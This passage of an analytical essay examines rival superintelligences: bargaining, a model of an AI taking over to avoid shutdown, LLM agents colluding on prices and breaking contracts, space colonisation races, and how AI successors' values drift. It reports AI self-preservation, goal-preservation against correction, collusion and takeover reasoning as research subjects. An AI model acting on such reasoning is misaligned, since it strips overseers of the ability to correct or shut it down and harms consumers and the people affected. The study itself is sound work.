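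Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage in those cases, called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. The sides need only agree that, if bargaining fails, they will replace the destructive outcome with a milder one that ranks the same way for both. They don't have to agree on what is fair. For example, A and B might calculate who would have won the war and give that side the prize. A's average result would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and B's from 0.2 to 0.3.

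This is hard to do safely, because a less destructive war is also more tempting. Suppose the two would have settled peacefully at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Under the agreement, B would prefer the imaginary war, which is worth 0.3 to it, so A would be worse off for having signed. The agreement is safe only if both keep bargaining exactly as if failure would mean a real war. Two programs that can read each other's code might guarantee this, but they would still need a way to make the loser of an imaginary war give up a real prize.

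### Whether one AI with a motive is enough

Saklakov is more pessimistic. He conjectures that even one AI that would lose nothing by trying to seize power could destabilise a system of several AIs and draw the others into conflict. He does not prove this, and his formal results cover only one AI facing one human authority.

In his model, the AI earns 1 unit in each period it keeps running, and it values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. Humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period. Its expected future is worth about 50 units if it cooperates, and 99 units minus its losses in the fight if it takes over. It therefore gains by fighting whenever those losses are below about 49 units. He argues that when the AI would lose nothing overall by fighting, the humans have to expect an attack and try to shut it down first, so peace cannot last.

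In the same model, either of two changes would remove the AI's motive to take over. If humans could reliably promise never to shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100 units and taking over at most 99. If other AIs would punish a takeover, the motive would also disappear, provided the AI stood to lose more than 49 units. Fearon would ask what prevents the parties from finding an arrangement of this kind. Saklakov's model can't be used to answer that question, because it leaves out bargaining and assumes that every takeover succeeds. His conjecture is plausible for an AI that enjoys conflict, or one that could win by surprise before the others could react. It is much less convincing for an AI that merely wants more than it has, since nearly every party to a treaty wants that too.

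### How today's AI agents handle agreements

Several recent experiments put language models in simpler versions of these situations. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests a problem much like B's fear of a rising A. A seller must spend money adapting a product to one buyer. Once the money is spent, the buyer can demand a very low price, so a seller that expects this won't invest. The researchers tried several arrangements, including contracts that gave one side an option to trade on agreed terms. Sellers invested only when the contract also ruled out renegotiation.

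The sellers had good reason to be careful, because in a separate test buyers would pay at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 once the seller had invested. The researchers had told the agents to maximise profit, but the agents made the same investment choices in a version without that instruction. They behaved almost exactly as theory predicts rational players would, so the result is more relevant to superintelligence than a simple mistake would be.

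Other agents did worse than rational players would. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that makes gradual concessions. They often left out useful terms for changed circumstances, and they broke contracts when doing so benefited them. Telling them not to break contracts, or giving them a reason to care about future dealings, reduced the cheating but often lowered the value they got from the contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents wrote their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language, but performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

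Some of this is probably a lack of skill. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) ran simulated negotiations with models from four families. All 135 runs with the models' built-in reasoning switched on ended without agreement, as did 179 of the 180 runs with it switched off. When the researchers gave the agents a ledger to work from, 141 of 180 runs under the same rules ended in a negotiated deal. A deal had been available before, but the models needed a fairly simple aid to find it. A superintelligence would presumably not need one, so failures like these are weak evidence about whether its agreements would hold.

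Current AI can already write conditional strategies of the kind Tennenholtz described in *Program Equilibrium*. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs to play games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program received its opponent's source code before play began. The models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. But the experiment guaranteed that the code was genuine, and rival superintelligences would have to verify that for themselves.

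The best evidence that AIs can sustain agreements comes from price collusion of the kind Trivedi and colleagues mention. Two sellers can both earn more if neither undercuts the other, and each can punish undercutting with a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports an earlier study in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided up markets without communicating directly.

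Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors, where profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The paper also notes that, in theory and in experiments with people, collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows. This supports the earlier point that a few powers could police one another more easily than many could.

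Whether an agreement holds also depends on how patient each AI is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which tests pricing agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1, starts from a theoretical prediction that collusion is harder when one seller cares less about the future. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation was worthwhile only if another round was more likely than not. A player that values each round less than half as much as the one before has the same incentives as one that thinks another round is unlikely, so its partner should not trust it. AIs with very different time horizons might therefore need an enforcer even if they dealt with each other every day.

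In all of these experiments, the worst possible outcome was a lost sale or a low score. A cheated seller could return for the next round, and no agent could grow powerful enough during the game to stop needing its partners. Rival superintelligences would have much better tools for making promises, but they would need those tools most when a partner could become that powerful, and nobody has yet tested them under that condition.

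## Whether distance in space protects what each power holds

Rival AIs that cannot make binding agreements might still live in peace if they were too far apart to hurt one another. Space has room for this, since the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars and the visible universe has some 200 billion times as many. Almost everything the powers could ever own is therefore outside the solar system and still unowned. The contest for it is mostly a race if whoever reaches a star first can keep it, but it may never end if a stronger neighbour can take the star later.

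### How selection works at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson modelled how such a race would affect those taking part. His colonists travel in craft he calls seeds. After a seed lands at a star, its colony grows for a time and then launches seeds of its own, many of which don't survive the trip. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached, so the first to land at a star keeps it.

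Suppose a colony doubles its resources every 20 years. It waits 100 years, then launches enough seeds for two to survive the 20-year trip to the next stars. A rival colony launches after 80 years, when it has half the resources, so only one of its seeds survives. But its descendants take 100 years for each hop instead of 120. After 600 years they are a full hop ahead, and the stars they reach are still unclaimed.

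Any colony at the front that leaves more than one surviving offspring could make the same trade, giving up the surplus for speed. The trade stops only when an average of one seed per colony survives. A colony at the front might therefore build a million seeds and lose all but one.

The colony also has little reason to keep anything back. While its economy grows faster than the value of a launch falls with delay, it does best to reinvest everything. Once growth drops below that rate, it does best to turn almost all its wealth into seeds at once. It will also use far more resources to make seeds sturdier. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, a seed with half the risk of destruction per light-year survives one time in a million, so it is worth a million plain ones.

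In the model, colonists who fall behind keep the same aims, so they hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting. But they don't use up everything. Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. For example, collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile for colonists in a hurry. Slower settlers with other aims could perhaps live on what the front leaves, though Hanson admitted he had not examined this possibility closely. A second wave at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would still reach about half as much space.

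The result assumes that colonists differ in their aims, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the wave lasts for enough generations for the fastest type to take over the front. Hanson also ignored differences in the resources needed to defend a star. If every colony kept to a plan that its founders had agreed on, none would leave early and there would be no differences for selection to act on. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

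### What a little extra speed is worth

If two powers were expanding in separate regions and one moved 1 per cent faster, it would enclose about 3 per cent more space in the same time, because volume grows with the cube of distance (1.01³ ≈ 1.03). The slower power would lose very little.

Between neighbours, the same 1 per cent difference in speed decides who gets almost all the space. Suppose A and B start ten light-years apart at the same moment, and A is 1 per cent faster. On the far side of B, B's front starts ten light-years ahead of A's, but A's gains one light-year for every hundred that B's travels, so it catches up after B's has gone 1,000 light-years. B is left with a sphere about 1,000 light-years across, and A gets everything outside it.

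In March 1998, Dai suggested to Hanson that the pressure for speed would apply only at such borders, so each power might leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson (1998) replied by email that he doubted the interior would stay that way for very long.

How easily A could gain that 1 per cent depends on how close to the speed of light both powers already travel. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy. If it makes probes from a fraction f of its resources and uses the rest as fuel to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

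| Share of resources burned | Speed of the probes, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 99.995% |

Burning 99 per cent of the material instead of 90 per cent increases speed by only 0.5 per cent and leaves a tenth as much for probes. Carlsmith worries that power-maximisers might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next, but a ship at 99 per cent of light speed can gain only about 1 per cent more. Gas between the stars may limit speed further. Sandberg estimates that friction with this gas would heat a metre-wide cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster.

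If both powers can reach the same speed limit, they would split the reachable universe almost evenly. With a speed gap of one part in ten billion, A could not surround B until B's front had travelled 100 billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, anything now more than about 15 billion light-years away is already permanently out of reach. Using more resources to expand faster would therefore help a power win the race only if a thriftier rival could not match its speed.

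### What it costs to reach other galaxies

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a way to skip most of them. A civilisation would take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They estimate this would take only 31 years, because each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. The civilisation would then launch self-copying probes directly at every galaxy within reach. A probe coasting through empty space uses no fuel, so a distant galaxy takes no more energy to reach than a near one. Each probe that arrived would settle its new galaxy in the same way.

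| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy, 30-gram machines | Time to collect the energy, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These times assume that the launches use all the swarm's power, which is a third of the Sun's output. They also assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where hitting a dust grain of less than two billionths of a gram could destroy a probe.

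The weight of the machine matters far more than the type of rocket. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design, while 30 grams is an educated guess based on living things such as acorns, which grow into large structures from a very small start. Nobody can yet build either machine. If the light one is possible, even an AI with 1 per cent of the swarm's power could collect enough energy for the fusion launch in 25 days, so all four AIs in the opening example could probably take part.

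Good values would not make the probes much heavier, either. Armstrong and Sandberg think the machine's software and blueprints would need little more than a few grams of storage. Instructions to make music or look after humans once the race was over would add almost nothing to that.

They also expect two or three rounds of launches to be enough to reach nearly every star, which would give selection very little time to work. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum essay that compares the two models, proposes another method, which it describes as more efficient and in many respects closer to Hanson's. Sandberg also found that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86 per cent farther if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed. But stops a billion years apart would still give selection far fewer chances than Hanson's wave, which lands and relaunches repeatedly within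 a single galaxy.

### Attack and defence between stars

Arriving at a star first is worth much less to a power that can't keep it. Whether a power can keep a star depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to take something compared with those a defender needs to keep it.

A defender has the whole output of its star and perhaps centuries to prepare. An attacker has to send everything it needs across light-years, then slow it down if it wants to capture the star rather than wreck it. Sandberg adds that a defender could burn its own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a net loss. He therefore treats claimed resources as safe, except from an invader that wants something other than resources. The threat to burn resources would not deter a power-maximiser that enjoyed seeing fuel burn, and a defender with humans in its care could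 hardly carry it out.

Attackers have advantages too. A one-kilogram projectile at 99 per cent of light speed carries as much energy as about 130 megatonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it comes from ten light-years away, it arrives only 37 days after the light from its launch. If it travelled at half the speed of light, the defender would have ten years' warning. A swarm of small factories around a star could use that time to scatter, though a planet couldn't be moved out of the way. The defender might also spread dust in the projectile's path and shatter it far from the target.

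An attacker can also choose where to fight. Suppose A and B each have 100 stars, and A uses a tenth of its total output to attack one of B's stars. The attack has ten times that star's output behind it, so the star can hold out alone only if defence takes at most a tenth of the resources that attack does. But A is then using the output of ten stars to win one, which leaves it weaker against a third power, C.

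Distance protects much less inside a single solar system. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. He thought the longer distances farther out would prevent such near-instant attacks. The essay argues that the delay might not matter if the energy still arrived, but leaves open whether such interstellar weapons are feasible. A laser beam gives no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But to hit something ten light-years away, the attacker has to guess from a ten-year-old image where the target will be ten years from now.

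Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours the defender. He isn't an expert on the physics, but their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, a power that wanted to hold its stars would have to keep building weapons, and power-maximisers wouldn't want to end the arms race.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent, which is a personal judgement, and estimated that letting power-maximisers compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The estimated loss follows if power-maximisers get everything when attack is stronger and nothing when defence is. But strong defences protect only stars that somebody already holds. If power-maximisers also reached half of the empty stars first in the worlds where defence wins, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100, or 60 per cent. The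 estimate therefore depends as much on who reaches the empty stars first as on who wins the wars.

### Harm that distance doesn't stop

Some disasters might spread through any defence, as Jordan Stone argued in a 2025 essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Once a civilisation has settled many star systems, any one of them might be able to destroy all the others. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised a similar worry about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If vacuum decay is possible, even an agent with few resources might be able to start it, so someone would have to police every region.

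A small risk in each system adds up. If a million independent systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 0.1 per cent in any century, but about 63 per cent over 100,000 years. Nobody has to intend any harm, and a balance of power would not help, because it deters only those who expect to survive.

One reader replied to Stone that a civilisation could defend itself against many of these threats, including hostile self-copying probes, and that others rest on doubtful physics. This is a fair answer to most of the threats, but distance would not protect a power if even one of them were physically possible and had no defence.

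Speed alone would not protect settlements from a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. Another reader of the essay suggested that probes flying apart at close to that speed would put some settlements beyond any harm, even if most of the others were lost. But a disaster starting ten light-years behind a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light would catch it in 1,000 years. The expansion of the universe offers better protection, because it eventually carries distant galaxies out of one another's reach. The same reader estimated that our own group of galaxies would be completely isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg's farthest targets would be out of reach much sooner, so a power could make part of its holdings safe by sending probes to them early.

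### Who controls the first launches

The stronger power may get more than its proportional share of the stars. Sandberg considered two groups that start from the same place and can see each other's plans. The richer group sends a probe to every target its rival chooses and uses its extra resources to get there first. An AI with 60 per cent of the solar system's resources could therefore end up with nearly all the stars. But once every probe travels at the maximum possible speed, extra resources only provide more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, so the shares would be closer to 60 and 40.

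For distant targets, a slightly faster probe matters more than an early start. A probe bound for a galaxy a billion light-years away can make up a year's delay by travelling just one part in a billion faster. A year's delay matters much more for nearby targets. A probe that leaves a year late for a star ten light-years away must travel at 99 per cent of light speed to catch one travelling at 90 per cent.

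Nearby stars also supply the energy for longer trips. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival would need 361 years by the direct route. But if the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years collecting resources closer to home, it arrives first, in as little as 214 years. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby resources itself.

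An AI that stopped its rivals from launching for even a few decades could take the nearby stars and use them to outrun everyone else. It could then settle galaxies the others could never reach, so its share would be permanent.

Banning all launches would instead give the powers time to agree on shares. Sandberg doesn't expect large-scale settlement itself to waste much, but he warns that nobody can enforce coordination across such distances. Bad ground rules, or none, could therefore lead to enormous waste after the settlers lose contact. An interview published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours includes a similar suggestion that we may want to set some rules for all our descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet.

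A ban would be hard to police. If someone could make the antimatter, launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's five-kilogram probes would take only about 1 per cent of the energy humans now use in a year. A single successful landing could grow into a rival with its own star. An AI that expected to fall behind would have the strongest reason to cheat.

Suppose A, B and C agree to divide the sky 40%, 30% and 30% before any of them sends out colonies. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, they need to enforce the agreement only until each has settled its own part, because after that each can protect what it has. If attack takes fewer, the agreement must also restrain colonies that will not exist for thousands of years, and it will be only as reliable as those colonies' obedience to the powers that sent them.

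## How values can change when one AI builds the next

A treaty that divides space among AIs has to bind AIs that do not exist yet. By the time a probe reaches its star, the AI that signed the treaty may have replaced itself hundreds of times, and the treaty will hold only if the latest version still wants what the first one wanted. An AI that plans to grow now and use its resources later also depends on its successors keeping its goals.

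An AI has a good reason to guard its aims. One that aims to make paperclips will predict that changing its aim to staples would leave the world with fewer paperclips. It judges that outcome by its current aim, so it resists the change. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) argues that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would protect its aims in this way unless its designers prevented it.

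An AI that wants to keep its aims may still fail to pass them on to a successor. A computer can copy a file perfectly, so an AI that never improved could keep its aims for as long as it had working hardware. The risk comes from the changes that make a successor more capable. Like humans building AI, an AI building a more capable one has to give the new mind the right aims and then check that it has them. It could run thousands of tests overnight, but the successor might be capable enough to pass them without having the right aims.

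### Training that changes more than intended

Developers already train models on text the models produced themselves. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied one such method. A model with some extra text in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the same model without that text learns to imitate it. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

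They started with 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely, and used a harmless phrase, such as "Excellent", as the extra text. Although the models were learning from their own safe answers, the share of unsafe requests they complied with on a standard test rose from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B. Their performance on mathematics and ordinary instructions held up. When a simulated user praised the refusals instead, Qwen's figure still reached 64 per cent.

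These results are close to worst cases. The researchers reported the point in training at which the models scored worst on two safety tests combined. The effect disappeared when they replaced the harmful requests with random harmless ones, and it returned only when they used harmless requests chosen to produce it. We therefore can't infer how far a typical successor would drift. The results do show that training on examples that all look fine can produce a very different model, and that tests of ability may not reveal the change. The effect was also more severe in larger models, across a range of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

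### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can pass to a successor through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student, a second copy of the original model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says the cat. The effect was reliable in several OpenAI models and also appeared, for some animals, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

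An AI reading its successor's training data would find nothing wrong with lists like these. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), preferences also passed through paraphrases of ordinary prose, even prose that contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's preference shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and a student that learns to predict the teacher's output learns the same shift. Students learned the shift whether or not the trait showed in their own output.

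Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. Researchers working with open models often train only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model was trained under Qwen's standard instructions to pick up a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under those instructions, but in only 12.9 per cent without any instructions. The original model mentioned them in 8.9 per cent of its answers.

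*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes this. In its experiments, traits passed without adapters, and between models that differed in size, design and original training data. Part of the disagreement may arise because some of those students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, which carry much more information than the chosen word alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, as an AI and its near successors often would.

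In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a trait through successive models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples to prefer owls, then had it produce 30,000 continuations of number lists. They removed any that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That model produced the numbers used to train the next one, and they repeated the process for ten generations in three separate lineages.

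When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls every time, the second generation 55.6 per cent of the time and the last 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The trait lost almost half its strength in the first step, then kept an average of about 90 per cent at each later step. Some decay was likely because every generation began as a fresh copy of a model without the trait. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages for having first models that produced plenty of usable numbers, so the exact rates may not be typical.

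When they removed the standard instructions, the last generation stopped mentioning owls altogether, but measurements of its internal activity still detected the shift on every prompt. Adding the shift from one of these models to the original model made the original mention owls. An AI that judged its successor only by behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that a trait had gone.

### Drift while an AI works

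A well-built successor could still change after it started work, as it learned from experience and built up records. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on goal drift, put language models in charge of a fund in a simulated stock market. The researchers gave each model one goal, such as maximising profits. It then received emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal, cutting carbon emissions, though none of them told it to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the model spent on stocks that suited its assigned goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2.

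When the instructions simply stated a goal of making profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With a goal of cutting emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted somewhat.

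In a second test, the models had to pursue one goal as a means to another, then switch back. The longer they had spent on the means, the more they drifted from the original goal. A lineage of AIs that sought power as a means to something else could come to maximise power in much the same way. Arike and colleagues found that models became more prone to repeat earlier patterns as their records grew longer, so the drift in the test may have come more from habit than from a change in what the models valued.

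*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first test with newer models. All except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after that model had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to identify the right goal without fully pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests.

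The handover is a better model of succession than the original test, because a new AI will usually inherit its predecessor's files and unfinished work. However, some of the drift may have been a misunderstanding. Several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares, and GPT-5-mini stopped making this mistake when told explicitly that the goal covered existing holdings.

### Aims that change on reflection

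An AI might also revise its aims on purpose. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals, because real situations bring goals into conflict. A system that likes both chess and draughts has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and if its designers never settled this, its answer will be partly new. The same is true when an AI has to apply an old aim to a situation its designers didn't foresee. An AI told to protect people might one day have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts as a person, and two successors faithful to that instruction could disagree.

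An AI that noticed its aims changing might try to stop the change, or it might see the change as moral progress. Most people now think abolishing slavery was progress and are glad that earlier generations didn't lock in their own views. But an AI that has already changed may be a poor judge of what its earlier self would have endorsed.

Sometimes an AI could better achieve its current aims by changing them. In a commitment race, it could rewrite itself to hate giving in to blackmail, and rivals who could verify the change would stop trying to blackmail it. Its successors might then keep the new aim long after those rivals were gone.

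An AI may also act on different motives when designing a successor than in its other work. Someone who loves food and jokes can write a moral theory that has no place for either. Similarly, an AI that is kind to the people it deals with might treat designing its successor as an engineering task, focus on making the new system powerful and easy to test, and leave out kindness without deciding to.

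An AI's minor motives are the most likely to get lost when it builds a successor. Suppose one motive accounts for half of an AI's decisions and 50 others account for 1 per cent each. If the AI leaves every motive below 2 per cent out of its successor's design, half of what it cared about disappears in one generation. After many generations, the AIs would still have the traits that every designer finds useful, such as skill at building tools and gathering resources. Care for humans might not survive, because each generation would have to interpret it again. This is speculative, and it applies mainly to AIs with many loosely connected motives, since an AI with a single explicit goal would have no minor ones to lose.

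### Why an AI can't simply prove that its successor is sound

A careful AI might hope to avoid these dangers by proving in advance that its successor would serve its aims. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored how an agent could approve a successor like itself, which could approve another, and so on. They ran into a problem in logic that they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule in the same system. A parent that could foresee everything the child would do, and so check each action in advance, would already be as clever as the child. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. The parent therefore has to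 trust the child's reasoning in general, by proving for every statement S that if the child proves S, then S is true.

Because the parent and child use the same system, this amounts to proving "if I can prove S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, which allowed two FairBots to cooperate, the parent could then prove every S, including that a disastrous plan was safe, so its proofs would be worthless. A parent with sound logic therefore can't prove that the child's logic is sound, so its own rule forbids it to build the child.

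The parent could give the child a slightly weaker logic, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one trustworthy. But the lineage would then lose reasoning power with every generation. A lineage that started 100 steps above the weakest logic it could use would have to stop after 100 generations.

Researchers have found several partial ways round the obstacle. One adds a counter of unknown size to the logic and lets each agent trust its successor while the counter is above zero. The counter drops by one with each generation, but no agent can prove how many steps are left, which is enough to avoid the contradiction. It is hard to say what such a counter would mean for a real AI. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some convenient facts about their environment. In *Paradoxes of rational agency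 and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't.

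Agents that reason with probabilities have an easier time because, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out, Löb's theorem does not apply to them. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that trusts its future beliefs, so if it knows what probability it will later give a statement, it soon adopts that probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that one form of this trust works only to a limited precision. Both results are about beliefs, and an AI could trust its successor's beliefs completely but disagree with the successor's aims.

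In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched proofs that, under certain conditions, agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One condition is that agents' rewards depend on what they do and not on how they think. A more realistic version of the result also assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

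AI lineages could still avoid drift despite this obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, and people train their own successors without proofs. But the obstacle does prevent an AI from getting the strongest guarantee in the simplest way, though it could aim for a narrower one. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that systems able to rewrite themselves attach a proof to each change. A proof might cover a rule such as never sending data outside a network, but nobody has formally defined caring about humans.

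### How small losses add up

Without a proof that its successor will keep its aims, each AI has to accept some error, and small errors compound. If each generation passes on 99 per cent of its parent's aims, about 37 per cent of the original aims survive after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), compared with about 99 per cent if each generation passes on 99.99 per cent.

| Passed on each time | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
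|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nothing |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a new generation of AI is built every month and each keeps 99 per cent of the previous generation's aims, half the original aims are lost in under six years. If each keeps 99.99 per cent, losing half takes about 578 years.

The figures could also describe the chance that a lineage keeps its aims intact in each generation. At 99 per cent, about 37 lineages out of 100 would still have all their original aims after 100 generations. Humans could fare very differently in a world where 37 per cent of AIs still protect them than in one where every AI cares about them 37 per cent as much as before.

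This toy model assumes that every step loses the same proportion, but in Vo and colleagues' lineages the first step did much more damage than later ones. AIs might also get better at building successors. If the loss per generation starts at 1 per cent and shrinks steadily, halving every ten generations, about 86 per cent of the original aims survive indefinitely.

How far a lineage's aims drift also depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. If each generation shifts the aims by one unit in a random direction, the changes partly cancel, and after 100 generations the aims are typically about 10 units from where they started. If every shift is in the same direction, they are 100 units away. Competition could push changes in a consistent direction by favouring lineages that drift towards growth.

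The biggest omission is that later generations may recover some of the aims that earlier ones lost. Suppose each generation passes on 99 per cent of the aims it has and also recovers a tenth of whatever its ancestors had lost. The share of the original aims that survives then settles at about 91 per cent. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a similar effect on knowledge. It reports experiments in which researchers trained lineages of small language models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with later models learning from the output of earlier ones. In one lineage, successive models lost rare words, and lost them faster if the researchers kept only the most predictable half of each model's output. Adding fresh text from the original book stopped the decline. An AI could likewise keep a record of its first aims, or a copy of its ancestor,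 for later generations to consult. But those generations would have to interpret the record correctly and still want to follow it.

Correction can also mean rejecting a bad change before it takes effect. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a system that keeps its base model frozen and changes only a small add-on and the surrounding software. Each change must pass a statistical test, and a fixed limit on the chance of error applies to all the tests combined. Such a limit can cover any number of generations. If the first change has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of being bad, the second 0.25 per cent, and so on, with the limit halving each time, the total never exceeds 1 per cent. But the tests can select only among behaviours the frozen base can already produce, and a lineage racing towards superintelligence would have reason to replace the base too.

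### Whether drift is avoidable

Capable AIs might refuse to let their values drift. An AI that could design a better successor should also understand the risks, and if it couldn't control them, it could decline to build one. Caution alone would slow its self-modification. To keep the total chance of failure over a billion changes below 1 per cent, it would have to keep the chance at each one below about one in 100 billion, so it would probably make far fewer changes.

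An AI with rivals loses ground if it refuses to build a successor. Suppose a successor would spend 90 per cent of its resources on its parent's aims, and an AI that refuses to build one ends up with half the resources it could have had. By the parent's own standards, building is worth 0.9 and refusing is worth 0.5, so it builds, and its successor does the same for the same reason. After ten rounds, the first AI's aims get 35 per cent of what they would have got from perfectly faithful successors. Refusing every time would have left those aims with about 0.1 per cent, so each generation had a good reason to accept some drift. A treaty to build successors more slowly could help all the rivals, if they could enforce it.

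Current evidence doesn't show whether greater ability would solve the problem. Menon and colleagues found that newer models resisted pressure much better than an older one, but in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the larger models became less safe than the smaller ones. No model in either study was trying to preserve its aims in a successor.

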